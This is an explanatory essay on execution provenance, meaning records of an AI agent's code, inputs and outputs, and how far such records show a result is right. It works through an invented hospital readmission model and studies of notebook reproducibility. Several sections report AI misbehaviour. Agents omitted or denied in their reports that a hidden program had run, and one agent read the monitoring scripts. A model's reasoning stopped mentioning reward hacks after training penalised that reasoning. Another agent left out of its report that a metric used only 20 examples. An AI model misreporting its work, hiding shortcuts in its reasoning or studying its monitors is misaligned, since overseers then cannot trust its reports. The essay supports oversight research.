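# Execution provenance as evidence that an AI agent's results are right

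## What a record of an agent's work is asked to prove

AI agents are language models that plan a task and carry it out with tools, such as an interpreter that runs the code they write. They now do whole data analyses and machine-learning experiments, and usually hand over the code, its outputs and a log of the commands along with the answer. Execution provenance is a record of which code ran, on which inputs, in what order and with what outputs. It matters because the overseer, the person who decides whether to rely on the answer, often has little else to go on. Pratt (2026), in *Symposium*, estimates that an agent can plausibly generate and test dozens or hundreds of hypotheses in a day, which is more than anyone will repeat by hand. Yet a result can be wrong even when the record is complete, and it can be right when there is hardly any record.

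In an invented case, a hospital gives an agent 10,000 past admissions and asks for a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted within 30 days. The agent reports 91.2 percent accuracy on 2,000 admissions that it kept out of training, and recommends that nurses use the model to choose whom to phone after discharge. It also provides a notebook (a document that combines code with its output) whose last cell prints 0.912, and a log that records the time of every command.

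The overseer finds 0.912 in both the notebook and the log. She now knows that the two files agree and, if nobody has tampered with them, that a program printed 0.912 that afternoon. She doesn't know whether the program would print it again or whether those 2,000 admissions were kept out of the model's training data, and she knows very little about how the model would perform on next year's patients.

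Scientists had words for these gaps long before agents existed, though different fields used them in contradictory ways. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defined two of the terms. Reproducibility means getting consistent computational results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies of the same question, each with its own data. A rerun tests reproducibility by running the recorded code again on the recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. A replication at the hospital would mean waiting for new discharges and measuring the accuracy on those. A result is right if it is true of the thing it describes, whether or not anyone can rerun it. In the hospital example, the result is right if the model gets about 91 percent of the hospital's admissions right.

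The statistician Roger Peng complained that people confuse these ideas. "A study can be reproducible and still be wrong," he wrote in *The Real Reason Reproducible Research is Important* (2014). An analysis might find that sugar causes cancer and give the same result every time it is repeated, even though the claim is false. Peng still defended reproducibility, because he thought it was the only thing an investigator can guarantee about a study. Outside mathematics, no single study proves a meaningful claim, but an investigator can let everyone see exactly what he did.

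The National Academies make the same point in a footnote. If the source code contains a mistake and a second researcher runs the same code, the new results will be consistent with the first but still incorrect. Open code does give others a chance to find the mistake by reading it. The footnote cites an attempt to reproduce earlier economic results, in which a close look at the software exposed errors in a statistics program that many researchers used.

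### Five claims between the files and the decision

To get from the agent's files to a decision about phone calls, the overseer needs all of the following to hold:

1. The record shows what the agent ran.
2. The recorded code gives the recorded output again.
3. The report states that output correctly.
4. The code and data are what the method requires.
5. The method supports the conclusion.

Any one of them can fail while the other four hold.

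Suppose the agent trained its model in a terminal session that the logger did not cover, then wrote a clean notebook that gives the same 0.912. The notebook presents a false history, even though the model is as good as the report claims. Engineers can partly address this problem by sealing the record. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for tamper-evident records of agent runs, guarantees that the record matches what the system observed crossing its boundary (calls to the model and to tools, effects on files and the network) and that anyone can detect later changes. The guarantee covers only observable execution, not whatever the model was "thinking".

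A rerun can also fail to reproduce a result for minor technical reasons. If the agent did not fix the random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices, the notebook may print 0.909 the second time instead of 0.912. The first figure still accurately recorded the original run, and the advice to the nurses hardly changes. The National Academies allow for such differences. They expect bit-for-bit agreement in most cases, but where parallel processors round differently from run to run, they consider each of the slightly different outputs equally credible.

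Suppose the notebook printed two accuracies, 0.912 on the training admissions and 0.874 on the held-back ones, and the agent's report gives 0.912 as the held-back accuracy. This is a misattributed number, one that exists in the agent's files but comes from a different experiment, metric or run than the one stated in the report. A rerun would not reveal the error, because it would reproduce both figures. Real agents leave similar gaps between what they report and what they ran. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a research agent that reported evaluating a circuit inside a language model with a correlation metric, but did not mention that it had computed the correlation on only the first 20 examples. The omission was discovered because a second agent followed the stated instructions on the full dataset and got a different, better figure.

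Wrong code or data can be much harder to spot. Some of the hospital's patients have several admissions, and the agent's code splits admissions at random, so some patients appear in both the training and test data. The model's predictions for these patients rely partly on what it learned about them in training. The intended method, testing on patients who were not in the training data, was sound, but the code does not implement it. This error is called data leakage, which means that information from the test data reaches the model before the test. Comparing the code, logs and report does not reveal the error, because they all agree on 0.912.

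Leakage is common in work by people. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers that document errors in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies, and found leakage in all 17. They treat the count as a lower bound because most of the reviews they drew on examined only the papers, not the code. Agents also measure the wrong thing. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, has a category for runs that measured a different checkpoint (a saved state of a model), dataset or split from the one named. One run in that category had passed as a successful reproduction. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) therefore stresses that checking that research code runs is not enough to assess it, because the code must also implement the intended algorithm.

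Even if the record, the rerun, the report and the code are all in order, the conclusion may not follow from the result. Suppose only 180 of the 2,000 held-back admissions ended in a return. A program that predicts "no" for every admission would get 1,820 right, or 91.0 percent. The agent's model got 1,824 right. Its accuracy is real, but four more correct predictions give the nurses no reason to trust the model's list. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the missing property "inferential reproducibility", meaning that the wider claims drawn from an experiment stand up to scrutiny. The paper distinguishes this from whether the outcomes stay stable when others repeat the experiment.

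*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance for language-model agents, makes a related distinction. It represents a run as a graph that links pieces of evidence and steps of execution, and it separates links of influence from links of support. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. Logging software captures influence more or less automatically, but a person or another program has to judge support. The later claims on the list are mostly about support.

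### The advocates' case

Overseers can question a human colleague, who also has a reputation to protect. An agent will answer questions too, but *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) points out that the agent's answers may not reflect how it actually reached the result, and that it faces no consequences for a bad one. The argument for provenance is that a record of the agent's work has to serve as the check that social pressure provides among people.

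Agents are also unusually easy to record because they act through software, which can log each step as it happens. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AI science as having "intrinsic auditability", since laboratories may be able to store reasoning traces, intermediate data and code, at least for a time, which could make it easier than ever to establish where a result came from. Most human scientists do not use tools that would log their decisions, and many do not share their code or data. The National Academies cite a survey of 400 algorithms from two top AI conferences in which 6 percent of the presenters shared their code and 30 percent shared the data they had tested on. By comparison, the output of the research agent Kosmos that *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) examined came in 50 capsules of executed notebooks, transcripts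 and other files.

Some advocates would make this a condition of publishing. The "traceable" level in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) requires a public change history for every file, the full transcript of prompts, a path back to the raw observations, and a "supervision log" of the steps the researcher took without AI. The paper says such a record would "(almost) prove" the chain of events. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes keeping every message between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents, so that a reader can see who decided what.

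Builders often publish less than their agents could record, though. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, reviewed 24 research systems and found that 83 percent released code, but only 38 percent released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Tomašev and colleagues themselves worry that people may be unable to read such long logs.

The other half of the case, that a trace lets an overseer rely less on the agent's word, is stronger. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) separates what the agent contributes to a trace (reflections and tool inputs) from what its environment returns (tool outputs and execution feedback). An overseer who distrusts the agent can discard its reflections, without having to decide whether its explanation is sincere, and still have the outputs and code that she can run herself.

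VERITAS is a system that tests hypotheses about heart and brain scans. Its agents plan an analysis, outline the relevant structures in the images, write and run the statistics, and give a verdict. Separately, a fixed rule, rather than an agent's judgement, converts the p-value, the direction of the effect and the statistical power into a label such as "supported" or "underpowered". In *VERITAS*, Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold (2026) tested the system on 64 hypotheses. With the strongest models they used, its majority verdict was correct for 81.4 percent of the testable hypotheses, and 86.6 percent of runs reported the test type, sample sizes, effect size and p-value that an outsider needs to check the result. They conclude that even the system's failures can be diagnosed.

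That is a real advantage for finding out why a verdict was wrong once somebody looks, but it is not enough reason to believe the verdict. In the same experiments, single models working alone gave up to 92 percent correct verdicts on the five hardest hypotheses. None of their statistical outputs earned the correct label, so even the correct verdicts lacked valid support.

Advocates disagree about how much a record should deliver. Pratt, who built a system of unalterable records for communities of research agents, asks for the least. He compares the record to scientific publication, which let readers assess how far to trust a claim but never certified that it was true. Readers may reasonably trust a claim enough to spend a little on the next experiment but not enough to treat a patient. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) is stricter, requiring every claim in a paper to carry a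 chain of evidence that supports it. Its audit reruns the code to check the score, looks for solutions that cheat the task, looks up the references and compares the described method with the code. None of those four checks tests whether a faithfully executed method warrants the conclusion, so the hospital's 91.2 percent could pass them all. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) adds that reviewers must be able to verify a claim with far less effort than the agent spent producing it, so a system that forces them to rerun experiments fails. By that standard, a notebook and a log do not make the hospital's result auditable.

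### How much a passed check tells

The 86.6 percent for VERITAS covers all runs, the right verdicts and the wrong ones together. To know whether a full set of statistics is any evidence of a right verdict, an overseer would need the two rates separately. The likelihood ratio compares them. It is how often right results pass a check, divided by how often wrong results pass it:

LR = P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)

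Doctors use the same ratio for diagnostic tests. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* explains that it indicates how many times more likely a test result is in people with a disease than in people without it. By Bayes' rule, once a result passes a check, the odds that it is right are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough scale, on which a ratio between 1 and 2 is a minimal increase and one above 10 is large and often conclusive.

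If a check passes every result, right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. An overseer who gave the agent a 60 percent chance of being right still gives it 60 percent. Finding 0.912 in the hospital's notebook is close to such a check, because an agent that leaked patients into the test set would record the same line as one that didn't.

Rerunning the notebook does somewhat better, by an amount that depends on the mix of errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 percent of right results survive a rerun. Among wrong results, 70 percent are consistent errors, which survive just as often, and 30 percent are numbers with no working code behind them, which never survive. Then P(pass | wrong) is 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.665, and the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.665, about 1.4. A pass raises the overseer's confidence in the result from 60 percent to 68, while a failure lowers it to about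 18, so the rerun is most useful when it fails. But this requires that sound code usually reruns successfully. If missing files and changed software versions meant that only 60 percent of right results and of consistent errors survived, a pass would still raise her confidence to 68 percent, but a failure would lower it only to 51.

Repeating the check does not help, because likelihood ratios from several checks multiply only if the checks err independently. If a data split leaks patients between the training and test sets, it leaks them on every rerun. A pass is even weaker evidence when the agent can see the check and try again. If the agent revises its work until the check passes, without fixing what is wrong, P(pass | wrong) rises towards 1 and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

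## How an agent's steps are recorded, and what the record leaves out

Every check on an agent's work starts from files that software saved while the agent was running. Many recording systems build on W3C PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. PROV describes how a piece of data came about in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a piece of data, such as a file or a number. An activity is a process, such as one run of a script. An agent is the person, organisation or program responsible for an activity. A PROV record could therefore list both the hospital's overseer and the AI agent whose work she is checking as agents.

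### The graph of one run

Suppose the hospital's AI agent did its work in four steps. A recording program would note what went into each step and what came out:

| Activity | Entities it used | Entities it generated |
|---|---|---|
| Split the data | `admissions.csv` | `train.csv`, `test.csv` |
| Train the model | `train.csv` | `model` |
| Measure accuracy | `model`, `test.csv` | 0.912 |
| Write the report | 0.912 | `report` |

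PROV represents this table as a graph. Each entry in the middle column becomes a `used` link from the activity to the entity, and each entry in the right column becomes a `wasGeneratedBy` link from the entity to the activity. All four activities have a `wasAssociatedWith` link to the AI agent. A `wasInformedBy` link runs from one activity to another whose output it used, so "measure accuracy" has one to "train the model".

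The links point backwards in time, so the overseer can trace 0.912 to the measurement, from there to the model and the test file, and from both of those to the split and the 10,000 original admissions. If the agent had mistakenly measured accuracy on the training data, the graph would contain a `used` link from the measurement to `train.csv`, and she could spot the error without reading any code.

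She can't tell from the graph that patients leaked between the training and test files. The graph would have the same items and links if the agent had kept each patient's admissions together, because the difference lies inside the splitting code. A thorough recorder saves that code as another entity that the split used, so she can at least read it. But `wasGeneratedBy` links a number to the activity that generated it whether the number is right or wrong.

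Provenance graphs also tend to leave out the data files themselves. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph's typical contents as parameters, summary figures and pointers to data files stored elsewhere. If someone overwrites `test.csv` a week later, the pointer leads to a version the agent never used. Some formats, such as Workflow Run RO-Crate, let researchers package the files with the description of the run.

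### Prompts, model responses and tool calls

Scientific workflow software traditionally ran steps set in advance. An AI agent chooses each step as it goes, usually by sending a prompt to a language model and acting on the response. A graph of the four steps alone would not show why the agent split the admissions at random. Some agent frameworks save prompts and responses, but Souza and colleagues point out that they typically keep them separate from the rest of the workflow, which makes it hard to trace what a bad response later affected.

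PROV-AGENT puts everything in one graph. It represents an AI agent as a special kind of PROV agent, and each tool use and language model call as an activity. Each model call uses a prompt and a description of the model, including its name, provider and temperature (a setting that controls how much the output varies). The call generates a response, which is linked to the agent. If a tool relies on the response, a `wasInformedBy` link runs from the tool's activity to the model call.

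The hospital's graph would now include a call to the model just before the split. The prompt might list the columns of `admissions.csv`, and the response might contain the code for a random split. An overseer who already suspected a leak could read both to check whether anyone had told the model that patients can have several admissions.

To capture all this, a developer adds a short marker above the code of each tool and wraps the object through which the program calls the model. The recorder then logs every such call, whether or not the agent mentions it in its report. But the entry for a tool call covers only the tool's inputs and outputs, and often one of an agent's most useful tools is one that runs any script the agent writes. The recorder logs that whole script as a single activity. The overseer gets the script's text and whatever it returned, but not intermediate results, such as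 a filtered table or two models that the script trained and threw away, unless the script saved them. About the agent itself, the first version of PROV-AGENT records only an ID and a name, although its design allows for recording the versions of models and tools.

A companion paper by many of the same researchers, *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025), covers questioning such records in ordinary language. It includes a sample entry from a chemistry workflow on the Frontier supercomputer that calculates the energy needed to break chemical bonds. The entry lists molecular fragments and several numbers under `used`, and an energy of about 98.65 for one carbon-hydrogen bond under `generated`. It also has start and end times 57 milliseconds apart, the name of the machine, the processor load and the status "FINISHED", but no unit for the energy.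 The entry gives the program's result to sixteen digits, but a reader needs some chemistry to judge whether the number is plausible.

The main test of PROV-AGENT used a metal 3D-printing workflow at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. As the printer builds a part, sensors measure each layer and a physics model predicts how different settings would affect the next. A program scores the settings, and an agent that calls the language model GPT-4o picks one. A part can have thousands of layers, and each choice feeds into the next, so one bad choice can spoil the part.

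Souza and colleagues give five example queries for this graph. A user can trace a choice back to the sensor data, retrieve the prompt and response behind it, or follow its effects forward to later layers. The graph can help find the cause of a faulty decision and the damage it did, but only after someone has noticed that the decision was faulty. The researchers demonstrated the queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live link from the sensors was still under development. They did not measure how often the graph leads users to an error.

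### Hashes, signatures and attestations

Anyone with access to an ordinary log can edit it, but cryptography can make such edits detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, altering an entry means that the hash stored in the next one no longer matches. A forger could hide the change by recomputing the later hashes, but if the log has a digital signature, they would also need the secret key to sign it again. An attestation is a signed statement about how something was produced, for example that a particular server built a program from particular source code.

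Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, work out what a sealed record of an agent's run can guarantee. They describe a run by a contract C, which sets out what the agent may do, a stream T of signed events, and a replay context R. The replay context holds what a verifier needs to reconstruct the run, such as software versions, random seeds and copies of outside inputs. A run is valid if it meets the following condition:

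PoE(C, T, R) = 1 ⇔ WF ∧ I₁ ∧ I₂ ∧ I₃ ∧ I₄ ∧ I₅ₐ

- WF means that the record is well formed.
- I₁ requires a current contract that authorises the run.
- I₂ requires that a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, approved every action that had an effect.
- I₃ requires that no effect follows from an action the gateway refused.
- I₄ requires an intact chain of hashes and signatures.
- I₅ₐ requires that each event's hash of its software, settings and inputs matches the replay context.

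The paper's example is an agent that looks up two weeks of share prices. If an attacker later swaps the stored web response for different prices, the hashes no longer match and the validator rejects the record. But if the website originally returned wrong prices, the hashes still match. Replaying the run wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the replay reads the saved response instead of fetching the prices again. This design is reasonable because live sources change, and a replay that consulted them might produce a different result. However, the conditions all concern permission and history, so a run can satisfy them all and still give a false answer.

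Even the guarantee about history assumes that nobody has stolen the recorder's key, that the event stream is complete, and that each step declares everything it depends on. Cryptography can't ensure these conditions. Rhodes and Kang include separate terms for missing events and undeclared inputs in their bound on the system's failures, and they say that controls such as careful handling of credentials have to keep these terms small. If an agent bypassed the gateway in, say, 1 run out of 100, stronger signatures wouldn't make the record any more complete. Sealing the record added little overhead in a prototype on a single machine, about 2.7 milliseconds for a minimal run and 4.4 percent for a batch of simultaneous runs.

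Other signed records have the same limit as agents' signed logs. C2PA is a standard for signed information about the origin and editing of photographs and video, but a photograph with a valid signature can still show a staged scene. SLSA is a framework for attestations about how a program was built from its source code. Rhodes and Kang note that build attestations of this kind don't cover what happens during a live agent run. The attestations also don't show that the program is safe to use.

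That last inference can fail badly. In August 2026, ten malicious versions of a programming package called OpenAPI React Query Codegen appeared on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. All ten carried valid provenance, according to the security firm Socket's own report, *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Provenance on npm is a signed statement that links a package to its source repository and build process. If an attacker gets bad code into the genuine process, the statement can be accurate even though the package is malicious. A developer who checked only the provenance would have had no reason to reject any of the ten versions.

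A valid signature on the notebook would give the hospital good evidence that nobody had changed the file since the recorder signed it. It would give almost no evidence about whether the model is any good (the likelihood ratio is about 1), because the software signs leaky and sound models alike.

### Work that never enters the record

A provenance graph doesn't show where its first inputs came from. The hospital's graph begins with `admissions.csv`, an entity with no `wasGeneratedBy` link. A clerk may have exported the file from the hospital's database and left out the patients who died, or the agent may have cleaned it in an earlier session, and the graph would look the same. An agent can also carry over notes from previous sessions, and the replay context in *Proof of Execution* includes a hash of the agent's memory and the version of the software that plans its actions. The language model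 is another starting point. A record can name the model and its settings, but the overseer can't tell from these whether the model saw the test questions during training, which matters a lot when the test is a public benchmark.

To prevent unrecorded work, Rhodes and Kang propose that a single program, separate from the agent, hold all the credentials for changing files and acting on outside systems. The agent would have to go through that program, and the recorder would seal an entry before each change took effect. At the hospital, the agent would then be unable to save a file or alter the database without a record. But this arrangement covers only lasting changes and outside effects, so an experiment that the agent runs in memory and then discards may go unrecorded.

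These forgotten experiments matter because picking the model with the best test result tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose the agent trained 20 models, each with a true accuracy of 90 percent, and their errors are unrelated. With 2,000 test admissions, each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000), or about 0.67 percentage points. The best of the 20 measurements is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, at just over 91.2 percent. The agent could report that figure with a complete and accurate record of the run that produced it. Models trained on the same data tend to share many of their errors, so in practice the boost would probably be smaller, but the overseer can't estimate it unless she knows that there were 20 models.

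Ding and colleagues surveyed research agents and tried to determine whether each system disclosed how it selected its results. Their two coders agreed less often on this than on which files a system had released, which suggests that selection is hard to judge from what the builders publish. Ding and colleagues contrast today's agents with the Robot Scientist, a system that automated yeast genetics experiments two decades ago and logged its hypotheses in machine-readable form. An auditor of that system could see the hypotheses that failed as well as the ones that worked.

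When every run is kept, someone has to work out what the runs support. In *From Trajectories to Evidence*, Zhuang, Lao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company whose research agents adapt ideas from published papers to its recommendation system. Each adaptation takes several rounds of changing the code and measuring the effect. A later valid round beat the first for 26 of 30 papers, but the last round was worse than an earlier one for 22 of them. An overseer who looks only at the last round would therefore often miss the best result the agent measured.

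Zhuang and colleagues take this as a sign that later changes sometimes erase earlier gains, but some of it may be chance. If each paper had four equally good rounds that differed only by luck, the last would fall short of the best in three cases out of four, or 22 or 23 of the 30. Kuaishou may have enough data to make such chance differences small, but the count of 22 doesn't show how much of the pattern is due to chance. Anyone who reports the best round also faces the hospital's selection problem.

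Their own system keeps the whole history but lets later agents build on only part of it. It groups the rounds that tried the same change, and sets aside those in which the code did not implement the proposal, the run did not finish, the comparison broke the protocol or the change removed the paper's central idea. It then checks whether the change caused the measured effect. It records each finding that passes, along with the conditions under which it held. The rest stay in the documentation, marked as "withheld".

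The same system also checks for omissions. A reviewer who reads only the agent's output tends to overlook what is missing from it. So a second reviewer sees the task and what the next step needs, but not the output, and lists the information that should be there. The software then compares the list with the output and sends back whatever is missing. At the hospital, a reviewer who had never seen the notebook might well ask how many models the agent tried, and the comparison would show that this number was missing. In one test, 11 of 15 bundles of plans for reproducing papers passed both reviews at the first attempt. However, the agent and both reviewers ran on the same language model, so information that this model tends to leave out could be missing from both the plan and the list.

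### Logs that the agent can change

If the agent wrote the hospital's notebook, log and report, or could have edited them, the agreement between them is much weaker evidence than if the hospital's own software had kept the log where the agent couldn't edit it.

In a security experiment reported in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simple data-processing task in a folder that also contained a planted file. The file held a harmless hidden program that left a marker on the disk if it ran. The researchers tested 15 models, with six trials each. Their platform logged every command and its output, and a monitor outside the agent's environment recorded whenever a file in the folder or at the marker's location appeared, changed or disappeared. They counted the hidden program as having run only if both sources confirmed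 it.

The program ran in 62 of the 90 trials. In 49 of those 62, the agent's final report did not mention the problem. The other 13 reports mentioned it, but in three of them the agent denied that the program had run, although the independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs.

The omissions are easier to excuse than the denials, because the users had asked for a data task, not a security review, and some agents may not have noticed the risk. But in 46 of the 62 trials, the agent expressed some awareness of the risk somewhere in its recorded text. Only 13 reports mentioned it, so in at least 33 trials the agent wrote about the risk while working but left it out of its report. An overseer could have found those remarks in the full transcript but not in the report.

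Inspecting the folder afterwards would have been unreliable. In six trials the marker was gone by the end, and in four more the agent had overwritten it, once with a summary of its task. One agent saved its own report at the marker's location although the hidden program never ran, so checking only whether the file existed would have raised a false alarm. The monitor could distinguish these cases because it had a history of every change, and the agent could not edit that history.

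Agents sometimes also inspect the monitoring. Yang and colleagues describe one that read the file-system watcher and start-up scripts "to understand how completion is verified". A log that an agent can read but not alter is still good evidence of what happened, but weaker evidence of how the agent behaves when it knows less about the checks.

The percentages may not carry over to other settings. Each model had only three trials in each of two conditions, all with the same simple agent software, and some agents may have guessed that they were being tested. The study was also about hidden programs, not wrong results. In the hospital's case, a monitor of this kind could show that the agent wrote five model files and deleted four, which would be a strong reason to ask about the deleted ones. It could not show whether the fifth model was any good, or what the agent had calculated in memory without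 saving.

### What the written reasoning omits

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and recording systems can save this text with the rest of the record. In the 3D-printing example, PROV-AGENT retrieves the language model's response to answer the question about "the reasoning behind the decision." The recording system can guarantee that the model wrote that response, but whether the response includes everything relevant depends on the model and how its developer trained it.

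In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google reported a training run that made a model's written reasoning less informative. The company had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to that reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the beginning of the run to 36.4 percent by the end.

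Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more frequent. If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. An overseer who searched the reasoning for signs of cheating would have found far fewer of them even though cheating had increased.

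Google also examined a comparable run after removing the training process's access to the model's reasoning. In that run, the reasoning still mentioned the model's shortcuts about as often as before, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

That policy helps keep the text informative but can't make it complete. Even at the start of the run, about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned. Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. An overseer outside the company has a harder task, since she usually doesn't know whether the developer of her agent's model ever made the same mistake.

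## How often recorded code runs again and gives the same output

An overseer who doubts an agent's account of its work can run the code herself and, if it is in a notebook, compare her output with the output saved beside the code. But a notebook file holds only the latest text of each cell and the output from the last time the cell ran, and someone may have changed the code since then.

### A notebook that cannot repeat its own output

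Users can run a notebook's cells in any order and any number of times, and the program keeps every variable in memory. Hidden state is values left in memory by cells that the user has since edited or deleted, or that ran twice or out of order.

Suppose the hospital's agent finds that 100 of its 2,000 test admissions have no follow-up record, so nobody knows whether those patients came back. It subtracts them from the total, then divides the 1,642 correct predictions by the remaining 1,900.

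| Counter | Code | Saved output | Output when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1] | `total = 2000` | | |
| [3] | `total = total - 100` | | |
| [4] | `round(1642 / total, 3)` | 0.912 | 0.864 |

The counter goes up by one each time a cell runs. The agent ran the middle cell twice, so it subtracted 200 instead of 100 and got 1,642 / 1,800, or 0.912. Anyone who runs each cell once, from top to bottom, gets 1,642 / 1,900, or 0.864.

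The missing number 2 is a clue that something happened between the first cell and the second, but the notebook might have contained no such clue. If the agent had first written `total - 200`, run the whole notebook, and then changed 200 to 100 without rerunning the cell, the counters would be 1, 2, 3 and the saved output would still be 0.912.

The overseer can tell from the mismatch that the saved code didn't produce the saved output, but not which of them is right. If only 100 records are missing, the rerun has exposed a real error. If 200 are missing and the later edit was a mistake, the saved 0.912 is correct and the code is wrong.

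An agent that starts a fresh program for every script avoids hidden state, but one that works in a long notebook session is as exposed to it as a person. People's notebooks often show signs of it. *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, 2019) examined 912,343 notebooks whose counters gave a single possible order of execution, and found a gap in the numbering in 76.9 percent and cells out of order in 36.4 percent. A gap doesn't prove that there is hidden state, because running a cell twice also leaves one, and that is harmless if the cell only draws a chart.

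### Two counts of public notebooks

Pimentel and colleagues also tried to run notebooks from the collection of about 1.4 million they had gathered from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They attempted every Python notebook with a clear execution order and allowed five minutes for each. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (Samuel and Mietchen, 2023) adapted the method to notebooks from the GitHub pages mentioned in 3,467 biomedical articles.

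| Stage | Pimentel and colleagues | Samuel and Mietchen |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks in the collection | 1,450,071 | 27,271 |
| Attempts | 863,878 | 15,817 |
| Packages in place | 788,813 | 10,388 |
| Finished without an error | 208,323 | 1,203 |
| Same output as the saved one | 34,836 | 879 |
| Same output, as a share of attempts | 4.03% | 5.56% |
| Same output, as a share of finished runs | 16.7% | 73.1% |

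The best-known figures from the first study are that 24.11 percent of the 863,878 attempts ran without errors and 4.03 percent gave the same results. For the biomedical notebooks, the equivalent figures are 7.61 and 5.56 percent. The 879 biomedical notebooks with matching results make up 3.2 percent of all 27,271, but that total includes notebooks in other languages that nobody tried to run. They make up 8.5 percent of the 10,388 notebooks whose packages installed.

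The studies differ most in the last row. Part of the gap may come from the notebooks, since GitHub has a lot of coursework and abandoned experiments. The first study also compared outputs character by character, so a new date or memory address counted as a different result.

Pimentel's team later repeated the exercise with more packages installed, different cell orders and a comparison that ignored small differences of this kind. Hossain and Koop (2025), in *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks*, report that the rate rose from 4.90 percent to 15.04 percent. The 4.90 percent is higher than the original 4.03 percent partly because it leaves out notebooks whose packages would not install. The 15.04 percent is generous because the comparison excluded images, so two quite different charts could count as a match.

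Most failures had mundane causes. In the first study, 29.2 percent of attempts stopped because a package was missing and 12.6 percent because the program couldn't find or read a data file. Another 14.5 percent stopped at a variable that no earlier cell had defined, which is a typical symptom of hidden state, although Pimentel and colleagues concede that running the cells in counter order may have caused some of these errors. Package problems were even more common in the biomedical study. Packages failed to install in 34.3 percent of attempts, and in a further 41.7 percent they installed but the notebook still lacked a dependency. Package problems therefore ended 76 percent of attempts before the analysis could be tested.

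Packages also seem to explain many of the runs that finished with different output. Only one of the 324 biomedical notebooks in that group came with a list of the packages it needed, compared with at least 353 of the 879 matching notebooks. Where there was no list, Samuel and Mietchen supplied a standard set, and they note that its versions may have differed from the ones the scientists had used. A recorder that saves version numbers therefore makes a rerun considerably more likely to match, whether the original result was right or wrong.

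### What a failed rerun is worth

Automated studies stop at the first error, and a person who can fix errors might reproduce more results. Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, tested this by hand on 19 notebooks from papers that *Nature* published in 2024. They read the documentation, looked for the data and spent up to an hour per notebook fixing errors unrelated to software setup. Two notebooks reproduced their results, and two more might have with extra time. Of the other 15, 11 lacked data files and four had package problems. None of these 15 ran far enough to produce evidence against a published figure.

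The rates are much higher where authors must provide a complete package of files. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, reproduced more than 85 percent of the claims in 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) report in *The reliability of replications*, though, that when the *American Journal of Political Science* started checking accepted papers, it could not reproduce any of the first 15 from the materials provided and often had to write to the authors several times.

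How much a failed rerun should lower the overseer's confidence depends on these rates. Suppose, as before, that she gives her agent a 60 percent chance of being right and that 70 percent of wrong results are consistent errors. If right results reproduce 85 percent of the time when rerun, roughly the rate in Brodeur's journals, a failure lowers her confidence to 36 percent. If they reproduce 5.56 percent of the time, as the biomedical notebooks did, a failure lowers it only to 59.6 percent.

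She can judge the result better by looking at how the run failed. A missing package should barely change her confidence. A run that finishes but prints a different number deserves more attention, especially if the new number is worse. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compared 513 original scores with the scores that later researchers got, and only 14.03 percent of the pairs were the same. Of 436 reproductions that were run under the same conditions and gave a different score, 258 (59.2 percent) were worse than the original. Random variation alone should have made about half of them worse. The reason is unclear, according to the review, but researchers would produce this pattern if they ran a system several times and published the best score, as would the hospital's agent if it reported the best of 20 models.

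### Eighty-five attempts at the same results

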